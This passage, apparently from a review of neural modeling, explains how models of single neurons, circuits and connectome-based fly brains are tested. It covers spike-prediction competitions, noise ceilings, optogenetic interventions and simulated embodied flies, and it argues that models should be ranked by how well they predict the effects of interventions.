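Researchers have also tested point neurons against living cells. In a series of competitions from 2007 to 2009, modelers tried to predict exactly when a real neuron would spike. In the main challenge, experimenters injected the same fluctuating current into a neuron from rat cortex several times and recorded its response each time. Competitors received some of the recordings to fit their models. For the rest, they received only the injected current and had to predict the spikes.

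*The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the scoring. A predicted spike counted as correct if it fell within 2 milliseconds of a real one (4 milliseconds in 2009). The organizers subtracted the number of matches expected by chance, divided by the average number of spikes in the predicted and real sequences, and rescaled the result so that a perfect prediction scored 1 and chance scored 0.

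A real neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same current, so its recordings do not score 1 against one another. The organizers therefore divided the model's score by the score between the neuron's repeated recordings, which is called the noise ceiling. If two recordings of a neuron agree at 0.8 and a model agrees with them at 0.6, the model's final score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

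The results favored simple models, but all the successful ones included some form of adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to fire less readily after it has just fired. The 2008 winner implemented adaptation with a threshold that rises after each spike and then falls back. It scored 91.4%, while a plain leaky integrate-and-fire model scored 48.2%. *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation* relates such a threshold to slow potassium channels, so here too a model can omit a mechanism and keep its effect.

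The 2009 competition used a current that varied over several time scales. The winner was again an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reports that it predicted 59.6% of the spike times of a pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an interneuron. *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) gives its pyramidal-cell score, scaled by the noise ceiling, as 76.2% in one passage and 71.6% in another. A simple leaky integrate-and-fire model could not exceed 38% on this task.

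These scores do not show that detailed models are worse. No detailed biophysical model met the 2009 deadline, and one that arrived late would have ranked third. Gerstner and Naud also point out that biophysical models can address the effects of temperature, changes in the chemical environment and drugs that act on ion channels, which threshold models cannot predict. The competition held these conditions constant, so the scores did not depend on predicting their effects.

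One 2007 entry did well without modeling a neuron. Jolivet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2008), in *A benchmark test for a quantitative assessment of simple neuron models*, call it the carbon-copy method. It predicted the response to a test current by copying the spike times from a training recording whose current had a similar mean and variance. It scored 66% overall, not far below the best official entry's 72%. On the test currents to which the neuron responded reliably, it scored 84%, level with the best models. The method worked because the organizers had generated all the currents from the same sequence of random numbers, changing only the mean and variance. Although the test data were new, they resembled the training data so closely that a good score required no model of how the neuron worked.

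Fitting and testing a model on similar currents can also hide the importance of an omitted mechanism. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* compares two models of six real pyramidal neurons. Only one model includes a mechanism that changes the firing threshold as the voltage changes. On a scale where higher is better, the model without the mechanism scored 0.76 and the model with it scored 0.83 when both were fitted to the main training recordings. When they were fitted instead to recordings meant for measuring how firing rate depends on current, they scored 0.49 and 0.75 on the same test. The mechanism looks like a minor refinement in the first comparison but seems to matter a great deal in the second.

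### What the noise ceiling hides

Dividing by the noise ceiling is fair to the model, since no model could predict random variation from the current alone. But it counts all variation between repetitions as noise, including variation whose cause a better experiment could measure. Suppose a neuron's firing times depend on a slowly changing chemical concentration that nobody recorded. Its changes make the repetitions agree less, which lowers the ceiling, so a model that omits the chemical can still score close to 100%. A score at the ceiling therefore shows that the model has captured what the repetitions have in common, but not whether the remaining variation has a cause worth modeling.

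The ceiling is also not a strict maximum. Naud and Gerstner explain that scores can exceed 100%, partly because modelers can fit each repetition separately and so follow slow drifts in the experiment. They add that the measure slightly favors models with no randomness. Reliability also differs between types of neuron. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* finds it highest in PV neurons, a group of inhibitory cells. Two models with the same scaled score may therefore have predicted quite different shares of the spikes.

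The simulated layer 5 cell has no such ceiling, because it always gives the same output for the same input. The 5.4% of voltage variance that the seven-layer network failed to explain was therefore entirely the network's error.

### Why valid neurons do not make a valid network

Researchers often want a fast model of a neuron so that they can connect thousands of copies. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained neural networks to stand in for detailed neuron models for this purpose. Even if each model neuron passes its tests, the whole circuit may still not behave correctly.

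Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, argue that this does not follow. Neurons and circuits can be very sensitive to small parameter changes, and how single cells produce network activity is usually part of what the modeler is trying to find out.

A small error in a model of a single neuron can grow when many copies of the model are connected. Suppose each neuron in a network fires at a rate equal to an outside input plus 0.95 times the average rate of the other neurons. The network settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the outside input. Now replace every neuron with a model that responds 1% too strongly to the others, so that 0.95 becomes 0.9595. The network settles at about 24.7 times the outside input, which is 23% too high. A 1% error would pass most tests of a single neuron, but here each neuron's error raises the input to all the others.

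Feedback of this kind can also expose the model neurons to conditions they weren't tested in. The experimenter chooses the inputs in a single-cell test, but in a network they come from other model neurons. If those neurons fire too often or too much in step, they may produce input patterns that the tests didn't include.

Gutzen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the network as a whole by comparing statistics of its collective activity with those of a reference. Modelers who have tuned the network to one data set need a second one to test it. A second set may be hard to find because recordings from whole networks are harder to obtain than recordings from single cells and vary more between animals.

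A network-level match doesn't validate the neurons in the network either. In *Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons*, Duggins and Eliasmith (2022) built networks from four neuron models, ranging from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to layer 5 pyramidal cells with four compartments and six types of ion channel. After training, all four kinds of network could perform the same tasks, such as multiplying two signals or holding a value in memory, so success at these tasks doesn't show which kind of neuron a network contains.

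## Neural circuits that agree until they are disturbed

Living animals can also produce the same behavior with differently built circuits. The best-studied example comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, repeating every second or two. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two. When the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires, followed by a group called PY. The circuit keeps producing this rhythm outside the animal, so researchers can record its activity while they heat it or change the solution around it.

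### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set its synapses and ion channels to produce this rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with seven synapses and one model neuron for each group. Each neuron had five or six versions with different conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each type of channel. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to a value large enough to hold the receiving neuron at a nearly fixed voltage. They tried every combination, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

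About 4 million of them (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The circuits that passed had little else in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak. Even in a group of 633 circuits that agreed to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses covered the whole range.

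The synapses do matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. A synapse can have almost any strength, but only if the rest of the circuit suits it. Suppose a circuit's output is a × b and the animal needs an output of 12. One animal can have a = 3 and b = 4, and another a = 2 and b = 6. The value of a differs between the animals, but changing a alone would alter the output in either of them. This kind of degeneracy therefore differs from conditional irrelevance, which requires that changing the omitted detail leave the behavior unchanged.

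An experimenter could tell the two animals apart by heating them. If heat adds 1 to a in both, the first animal's output rises to 16 and the second's to 18.

A simulation can show that such variety is possible, but not that real animals have it. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary this much and whether a database of simulated circuits can show that they do. Later measurements partly address these doubts. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that conductances and ion channel gene expression in the same identified neuron vary two- to sixfold between crabs. That range is wide, but much narrower than the one in the simulations.

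Degeneracy also makes it risky to build a model from average measurements. Marder describes 164 model neurons that each fired a single spike per burst, though their conductances varied widely. A model neuron with their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

### Heat and acid

Temperature is a useful disturbance because it alters all the ion channels at once, some much more than others. In crabs, the pyloric rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, and Marder reports that it does so differently in each animal. All the animals look normal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature.

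Changing the acidity gives a similar result. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, exposed 15 crab ganglia to solutions ranging from pH 5.5 to 10.4 (normal is 7.8). The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, but the ganglia differed at the extremes. At pH 10.4, one kept a strong rhythm while another became slow and weak, and at pH 5.5 some fell silent. *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* reports that the highest temperature at which the rhythm stays normal depends on the pH.

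These experiments show that animals with similar rhythms differ in some hidden way. Haley and colleagues think different conductances are probably the cause, but a crash doesn't show which ones differ. An animal's history matters too. Preparations from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, were still rhythmic. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* points out that extreme heat affects every part of the circuit, whereas some other disturbances change only one aspect of its output and so reveal more about the conductances.

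In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 model circuits with different conductances that all kept a normal rhythm from 10°C to 25°C. At higher temperatures, some went silent and others became irregular. The researchers then deleted currents one at a time to see how each contributed. In one model, deleting the A current, a potassium current, wrecked the rhythm at 10°C but left it almost normal at 25°C. In another, deleting a different potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. For most types of current, deletion had qualitatively different effects at the two temperatures in about half of the models.

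Deleting the second current at 10°C would give a modeler good evidence, from a real intervention on the omitted part, that the rhythm doesn't need it. That conclusion would still be wrong at 25°C. Because temperature was constant during the test, like k in the earlier example, the claim has to state the temperature at which it holds.

### Two circuits that differ when one area is silent

Temperature and pH affect a whole circuit, whereas optogenetics can target chosen types of neuron. Experimenters give those neurons light-sensitive ion channels and then switch them on with light. Switching on an area's inhibitory neurons silences the area, and switching on its excitatory neurons activates it.

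Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues use a simple case in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* to show why such interventions are necessary. Two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both silent. The circuit could be feedforward, with outside input activating A and A activating B, or recurrent, with each area receiving its own input and activating the other.

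Suppose that A receives input on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit, and that each area independently receives input on about 29% of trials in the recurrent circuit. In the recurrent circuit, the chance that neither area receives input is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so both areas are active on the other 50%. An experimenter cannot distinguish these circuits from undisturbed trials, however many they record. But if they silence B, A is still active on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and on only about 29% in the recurrent one.

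Sourmpis and colleagues then built two larger reference circuits, each with 500 spiking neurons in two areas, A and B. The recurrent circuit had connections from B to A, which the feedforward circuit lacked. They adjusted both circuits until each neuron had almost the same average activity as its counterpart. In both circuits, about half of the trials were hits, meaning that the circuit responded to the stimulus.

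The next step was to treat these circuits as unknown targets and train two kinds of network to imitate them, with one unit for each neuron. The generic network was of a kind that neuroscientists often fit to recordings. Its units had smoothly varying outputs, and any unit could excite some units and inhibit others, in either area. The biologically constrained network differed in four ways:

- its units fired spikes;
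- each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory in all its connections, a rule known as Dale's law;
- inhibitory units connected only to units in their own area;
- training favored sparse connections between the areas.

The researchers trained the networks on 1,000 undisturbed trials and tested them on 1,000 more. Neither kind of network received trials with light or information about whether B was connected to A. The score was a loss measuring how much a network's activity on single trials differed from the target's, so lower was better.

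The generic network did slightly better on undisturbed trials. For the feedforward circuit, its loss was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the constrained network. When the researchers simulated light on area B and measured the response of area A, the generic network's loss rose to 1.15, while the constrained network's rose only to 0.25. The results for the recurrent circuit were similar. Errors in the predicted change in hit rate averaged 48.5 percentage points for the generic networks and 7 for the constrained ones.

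The generic networks failed to match the reference circuits when the researchers silenced B. Every trial in the generic networks became a hit, whereas the hit rate did not change in the feedforward reference circuit and changed by only about 3 percentage points in the recurrent one.

Because these changes were small, a model that always predicted no effect would have done very well on the silencing tests. The hit rate therefore helped expose the generic networks but did little to distinguish a feedforward circuit from a recurrent one. Activating B distinguished them better, because it caused an early rise in A's activity only if B had connections to A.

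The comparison also favored the constrained network because the reference circuits used the same kind of spiking neurons and the same connection rules. It shows that the right constraints can help a great deal, but not that these constraints are right for a brain.

### Removing one detail at a time

To find out which constraints mattered, Sourmpis and colleagues trained more networks, leaving one constraint out of each. The table gives the losses for both reference circuits, without light and with light on area B.

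| Network | Feedforward, no light | Feedforward, light | Recurrent, no light | Recurrent, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |

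On undisturbed trials, removing either spikes or Dale's law left the fit as good as before or slightly better. A modeler with only those trials would have dropped both and concluded that neither was relevant. On trials disturbed with light, removing Dale's law made the loss several times larger, while removing spikes made no statistically significant difference overall.

The result for Dale's law arises because light acts on a particular type of cell, so a model has to represent correctly how that type affects its neighbors. In a network that follows Dale's law, an excitatory unit excites every unit it connects to. A network without the rule can make some of those connections inhibitory and still reproduce the undisturbed activity, if other connections compensate. When light drives only the excitatory units, those inhibitory connections push activity in the wrong direction. Inhibitory units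 with long connections cause a similar problem, because driving them in B directly inhibits A, which it should not.

Spikes may have mattered less because the simulated light drove a whole population of neurons for 40 milliseconds, so the exact time of each spike probably had little effect on the outcome. Sourmpis and colleagues expect spikes to matter more for interventions that depend on precise timing or target small groups of neurons.

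The evidence that a model can omit spikes is weaker than the evidence that it needs Dale's law. Each result came from only three to six training runs, and several of the losses under light varied widely between runs, so a real effect of spiking could easily go undetected. Whether spiking matters also depends on which output the model must reproduce. Spikes and sparse connections both seemed to help networks reproduce the early rise in A's activity in the recurrent circuit and its absence in the feedforward one, although the researchers consider this finding tentative.

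### The same test in mice

Sourmpis and colleagues repeated the comparison with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after a whisker was deflected. They fitted networks of 1,500 units to neurons from six cortical areas. Other experiments had silenced each area during different parts of the task, and they tested whether the networks could predict how this changed how often the mice licked.

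The generic network again fitted undisturbed trials better than the constrained network, with a loss of 0.62 against 0.76, but did worse on the interventions. Its average error in the change in licking was 21 percentage points, against 16 for the constrained network. Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the constrained network's improvement.

This advantage is much smaller than in the simulations, and an error of 16 points is still large. The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing three of the areas but tended to underestimate the effects of silencing the other three. The predictions were also not entirely independent of the experimental results. The researchers never trained the networks on trials with light, but they chose the strength of simulated light that made their model best reproduce the licking in the experiments. A stricter test would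 set the strength using some of the interventions and score the models on the rest.

The mouse results do support the main finding, because nobody built the mouse's brain to follow the model's rules. They also show that the ranking of two models can reverse when the score includes interventions. Sourmpis and colleagues don't rule out that a generic network could do as well with more data or different training.

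### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Dale's law and local inhibition are general rules about connections. A connectome, which maps the synapses between individual neurons, constrains a model much more tightly, and researchers now have one for some small brains. But it doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs or how active the neuron is without them.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this missing information matters. They used one simulated network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from fruit flies, one from a circuit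 that controls movement in larvae and one from the adult system that tracks which way the fly is heading.

The student needed recordings from only a small number of neurons to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the size of the network. For example, if 1,000 neurons all follow mixtures of the same two signals, the dimensionality is two. Without the connectome, students failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

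The wiring and the recordings provide complementary information. The theory also estimates which neurons to record next to improve the predictions most. Predicting neurons that weren't used in the fitting is a harder test than predicting the same neurons at a later time. But the test involves no intervention, so a student model that passes it could still respond wrongly to one.

### When most of the neurons are missing

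For most circuits, researchers have no connectome and can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model fitted to such recordings can have the wrong mechanism even if it has the right general form.

A network can hold a value in short-term memory with a line attractor, a continuous row of stable states along which activity stays wherever the last input left it. Neuroscientists have fitted models to recordings, found line attractors in the models, and proposed that the brain uses them in behaviors such as aggression. But a network can also remember an input without stable states, by passing it along a chain of neurons.

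A model can mistake activity that passes along a chain of neurons for activity that a single neuron sustains by itself. Suppose that random inputs enter a chain of 20 neurons and move along it one neuron per step. An output neuron adds up the activity of the whole chain, so each input affects it for 20 steps. Its activity at consecutive steps has a correlation of 0.95, because the two sums share 19 of their 20 inputs. If a researcher records only the output neuron, the best single-neuron model will have a neuron that sustains its own activity and loses 5% per step, even though the real output neuron doesn't sustain its activity at all.

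The two explanations predict different results if the researcher briefly silences the output neuron. Silencing it erases the memory in the model, but in the real circuit the activity returns at the next step because the inputs are still moving along the chain.

Qian and colleagues fitted models to part of a simulated network of this kind and obtained a score of 6.13 on a standard measure of line attractors. A model fitted to a network that did have a line attractor scored 6.67. Earlier work had treated scores of around one as evidence of an approximate line attractor, so by that standard the first network would have been wrongly judged to have one.

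The error doesn't occur in every type of circuit. Qian and colleagues prove that if the connections in a linear network form a normal matrix, a fitted model can't have longer-lasting activity than the real circuit. This includes every network where the connections between any two neurons are equally strong in both directions. But a researcher who has recorded only a few neurons usually doesn't know whether the circuit's connections form a normal matrix.

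### A simulated zebrafish with known mechanisms

Even complete recordings of the neurons can be misleading if a model lacks the circuit's input. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this with a simulated larval zebrafish that swims to follow moving patterns. The models had to predict the activity of the simulation's 36-unit neural circuit, and the researchers knew all of the circuit's rules.

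The researchers first gave the true model only the circuit's past activity, without the signals from the eyes. It made larger errors than a crude model that predicted average past activity. Suppose a neuron's activity at each step is half its previous activity plus half its input, and both activity and input stay at 1. A model with the correct rule but no input predicts 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, while a model that predicts no change is right. When the researchers gave the true model the signals from the eyes, its errors almost vanished.

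Next they used a language model to write and improve thousands of lines of candidate code to find a model that predicted the activity well. The search used data from three visual patterns and kept a fourth for testing. The best model's errors on new data from the three familiar patterns were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but its performance fell sharply on the fourth pattern.

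Because Lueckmann and colleagues knew the true circuit, they could see that one layer of the model was wrong. It should have responded to signals from an earlier layer, but its units responded mostly to each other. The model was therefore relying on its own recent activity in place of some of the fish's visual input, which worked as long as the patterns were familiar.

For a second search, the researchers supplied a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best model from this search did far better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with an error less than a thirtieth of the first model's. When the researchers pushed the circuit into an extreme state and let it recover, the second model followed the true recovery closely, while the first produced oscillations that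 the real circuit didn't have.

The list helped the second search considerably by ruling out the false connections that the first model had relied on. The simulation also had no measurement noise and no unrecorded units, so real recordings would be harder to model. But the first model's failure is informative because it occurred even in these unusually good conditions. More data from the same three patterns would probably not have exposed the failure.

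### Ranking models by interventions

Researchers usually rank models of neural activity by how well they predict new data collected under the same conditions as the data used to fit them. In both the mouse and zebrafish studies, this ranking would have selected the wrong model for predicting what happens when conditions change. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend instead ranking models by how well they predict responses to new kinds of stimulus or to interventions.

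García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) name and define this standard in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*. They consider large models that learn from many people's brain recordings and then adapt to a new person with a little extra data. Such a model has perturbational validity if, after adapting, it gives the correct probabilities for what the person's brain will do next, given the brain's current state and a controlled input such as electrical stimulation.

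Their argument for the standard uses systems that differ only in how strongly they respond to an input. Each system's rate of change is f(x) + bu, where x is its state, u the input and b the strength of its response. When u is zero, so is bu. Systems with b = 1 and b = 3 then behave identically, and no amount of data recorded without input can distinguish them. A doctor choosing a dose of stimulation would need to know b.

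García Alanis and colleagues tested the idea on simulated systems with two stable states. They trained one model on undisturbed activity and another on activity under varying inputs, then adapted each to new systems. With only two to five measurements of a new system, the second model predicted the effects of inputs better. Most of its advantage came from training with inputs at all, and less came from training on states that undisturbed systems rarely visit. The test was easy because the models received exact values for the rate of change instead of noisy recordings. A simple equation of the correct form also became competitive when fitted from scratch to more measurements.

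An intervention can distinguish between models only if they predict different results. Silencing area B distinguishes the feedforward hypothesis from the recurrent one, but activating A does not, because both predict that B will become active. Experimenters can therefore save effort by working out each model's predictions before choosing an intervention. They can also include a model that always predicts no change, to check that the test isn't too easy.

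The ranking also depends on the kind of intervention. Targeting cell types with light favors models that represent cell types correctly, and it may not reveal errors in spike timing or ion channel properties. A model that predicts the effects of silencing a whole area could still fail when an experimenter stimulates a few neurons at a precise moment or warms the circuit by ten degrees. A model intended to predict the effects of such interventions has to be tested on them.

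## Simulated flies driven by a wiring diagram

The most ambitious models built from a connectome simulate most of a fruit fly's brain. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The adult fly's connectome covers more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, so modelers have to estimate the neurons' other properties or leave them out.

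### A brain of identical neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) left almost all of them out. Its model has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same threshold, leak and reset. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, with a positive sign if the sending neuron is excitatory and a negative sign if it is inhibitory. The model treats neurons that use GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, based on transmitters that a classifier predicts from the microscope images. Simultaneous input from roughly 160 excitatory synapses is enough to make a resting neuron fire, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026).

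The model omits the shapes of the neurons, the variety of their channels and receptors, and the electrical junctions between neurons. It has no neuromodulators, hunger or learning. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously.

The constant is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes per second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a fly extends to feed. The strength of this response is therefore not evidence for the model, but the model's other predictions can be.

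Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Most of these experiments were interventions. In the largest set, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the brain region that controls feeding. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

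The model was right about 95% of the 106 types, compared with 87% (92 types) for always predicting no effect. More impressively, it identified 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false positive. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions, outside this screen, was 84%.

Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. But in the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. Likewise, activating them in real flies suppressed the response to a weak sugar solution but did not eliminate the response to one 20 times stronger.

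The model also predicted that two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would have different effects on one neuron in the grooming circuit. The groups make 103 and 78 synapses onto it, so a count of direct connections would suggest similar effects. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated it strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result.

The model's failures show where its omissions matter. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and inhibiting neurons that are already silent does nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in the fly, Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so frees the feeding pathway from inhibition. A second cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model. The model lacks neuropeptides, a kind of signaling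 molecule. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies fed as poorly as when Usnea was silenced.

Shiu and colleagues also varied the model. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depends on the real wiring. Changing the constant by 30% in either direction reduced accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Making glutamate excitatory had a larger effect. Bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) used a version with a different minimum number of synapses per connection and reversed signs for 44 neurons. That version reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original.

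### A visual system trained on a task

Modelers can also use training to estimate the properties that the connectome doesn't show. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) does this for the pathways that detect motion. Its network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters, because neurons of the same type share their properties. The network learned to estimate movement in video clips, and its training used no recordings of neural activity.

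The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten that did best on the task with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light turning on or off, and the median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The network also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are direction-selective and that the cells feeding into them are not.

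Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring and random parameters, the network still predicted the preferences for light or dark well but predicted direction selectivity poorly. A trained network with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

Even with both, the 50 versions did not all learn the same mechanism. T4c cells, one of four kinds of T4, respond to upward movement in real flies. The simulated T4c cells preferred upward movement in some versions, downward movement in others, and neither in a third group. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) gives the error of a network that always predicts no movement as 5.77. The difference in error between the upward and downward groups was therefore only about 4% of their improvement over that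 network.

A single recording can distinguish between versions of the model whose task scores barely differ. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the versions with the correct direction preference in T4c also had the correct light or dark preference in two types of cell that inhibit T4c. An experimenter who measured T4c could discard the other versions and use the remaining ones to predict the preferences of those two cell types without recording from them.

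### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video in which a simulated fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A few days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on brain emulation, reports that the posts drew millions of views.

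Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. The team, which included Philip Shiu, connected existing models of the brain and body in a loop that exchanges signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Food touching a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
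2. Shiu and colleagues' brain model calculates the resulting activity.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 triggers grooming and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints. The movements change what the fly senses next.

All of these output neurons except MN9 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In a real fly, the nerve cord turns these signals into leg movements. The demonstration has no nerve cord and instead uses walking controllers that had already learned to imitate the steps of real flies. The brain model sets only when the fly moves, how fast and in which direction. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

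The company acknowledges many limits. The neurons are simplified, and internal states, learning and hormones are largely missing. The demonstration uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The team also added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but the company calls the resulting activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. The company also says the results don't prove that structure alone can recover the fly's whole range of behavior, which is a much weaker claim than the word "uploaded" suggests.

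As a control, critics proposed replacing the brain model with a few lines of code that start grooming when there is dust, feeding when there is sugar, and walking forward otherwise. The video would look much the same because the same controllers would move the body. Carboncopies Foundation makes a similar argument about replacing the brain model with random noise or a model of another animal's brain, since a body with built-in walking controllers can turn almost any signal into a step. These arguments are based on how the system works rather than on experiments, but the description of the controllers makes them convincing.

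The controllers also hide quantitative errors. Suppose that grooming starts whenever aDN1 fires faster than 10 times per second. Brain models that give 20 and 60 spikes per second would then produce identical grooming, even if the true rate is 20. The behavior in the video was therefore likely whether or not the brain model was accurate, so it adds little to the evidence from Shiu and colleagues' experiments, which still support the model for the feeding and grooming circuits. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* instead applies the same neuron parameters, without retuning them, to a connectome that includes the nerve cord.

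### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (August 2026) gives a working example of a wrong brain producing the right behavior. Brunton, Abe and colleagues linked the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body.

The body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its joints and how they were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring, where each connection's strength was based on synapse counts and its sign on the transmitter. An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

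Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to teach it to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. The combined model walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination.

A worm's nervous system is an unrealistic model of a fly's, since worms have no legs and more motor neurons control a fly's legs than exist in the worm's entire nervous system. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behavior doesn't require a realistic brain, and that even accurate models of a brain and a body become meaningless when combined if the connection between them is wrong. They suggest that the worm's wiring served only as a source of varied activity for the decoder, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

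They didn't test this last suggestion, and the reviewers whose comments appear with *The digital sphinx* objected. One asked for controls that replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or another simple system, because without them it isn't clear whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Two reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have exploited a real rhythm-generating circuit. Walking is also rhythmic, so the approach might fail for a behavior that isn't, such as navigating by sight. The journal's editors still judged the evidence for the basic claim solid.

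The experiment also differs from Eon's in that the sphinx's decoder learned to use the worm's activity, whereas Eon connected its brain model by hand to controllers that others had already trained. In both, the skill of walking lies outside the connectome.

One reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. Even if the model had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, realistic walking would not have shown whether it was a good model. Shiu and colleagues' experiments suggest a better test, which is to silence or activate an identified neuron in the model and the same neuron in a fly, and then compare the effects. This test can't be used on the sphinx, because none of its neurons corresponds to a neuron in a fly.

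### Rewiring the connectome

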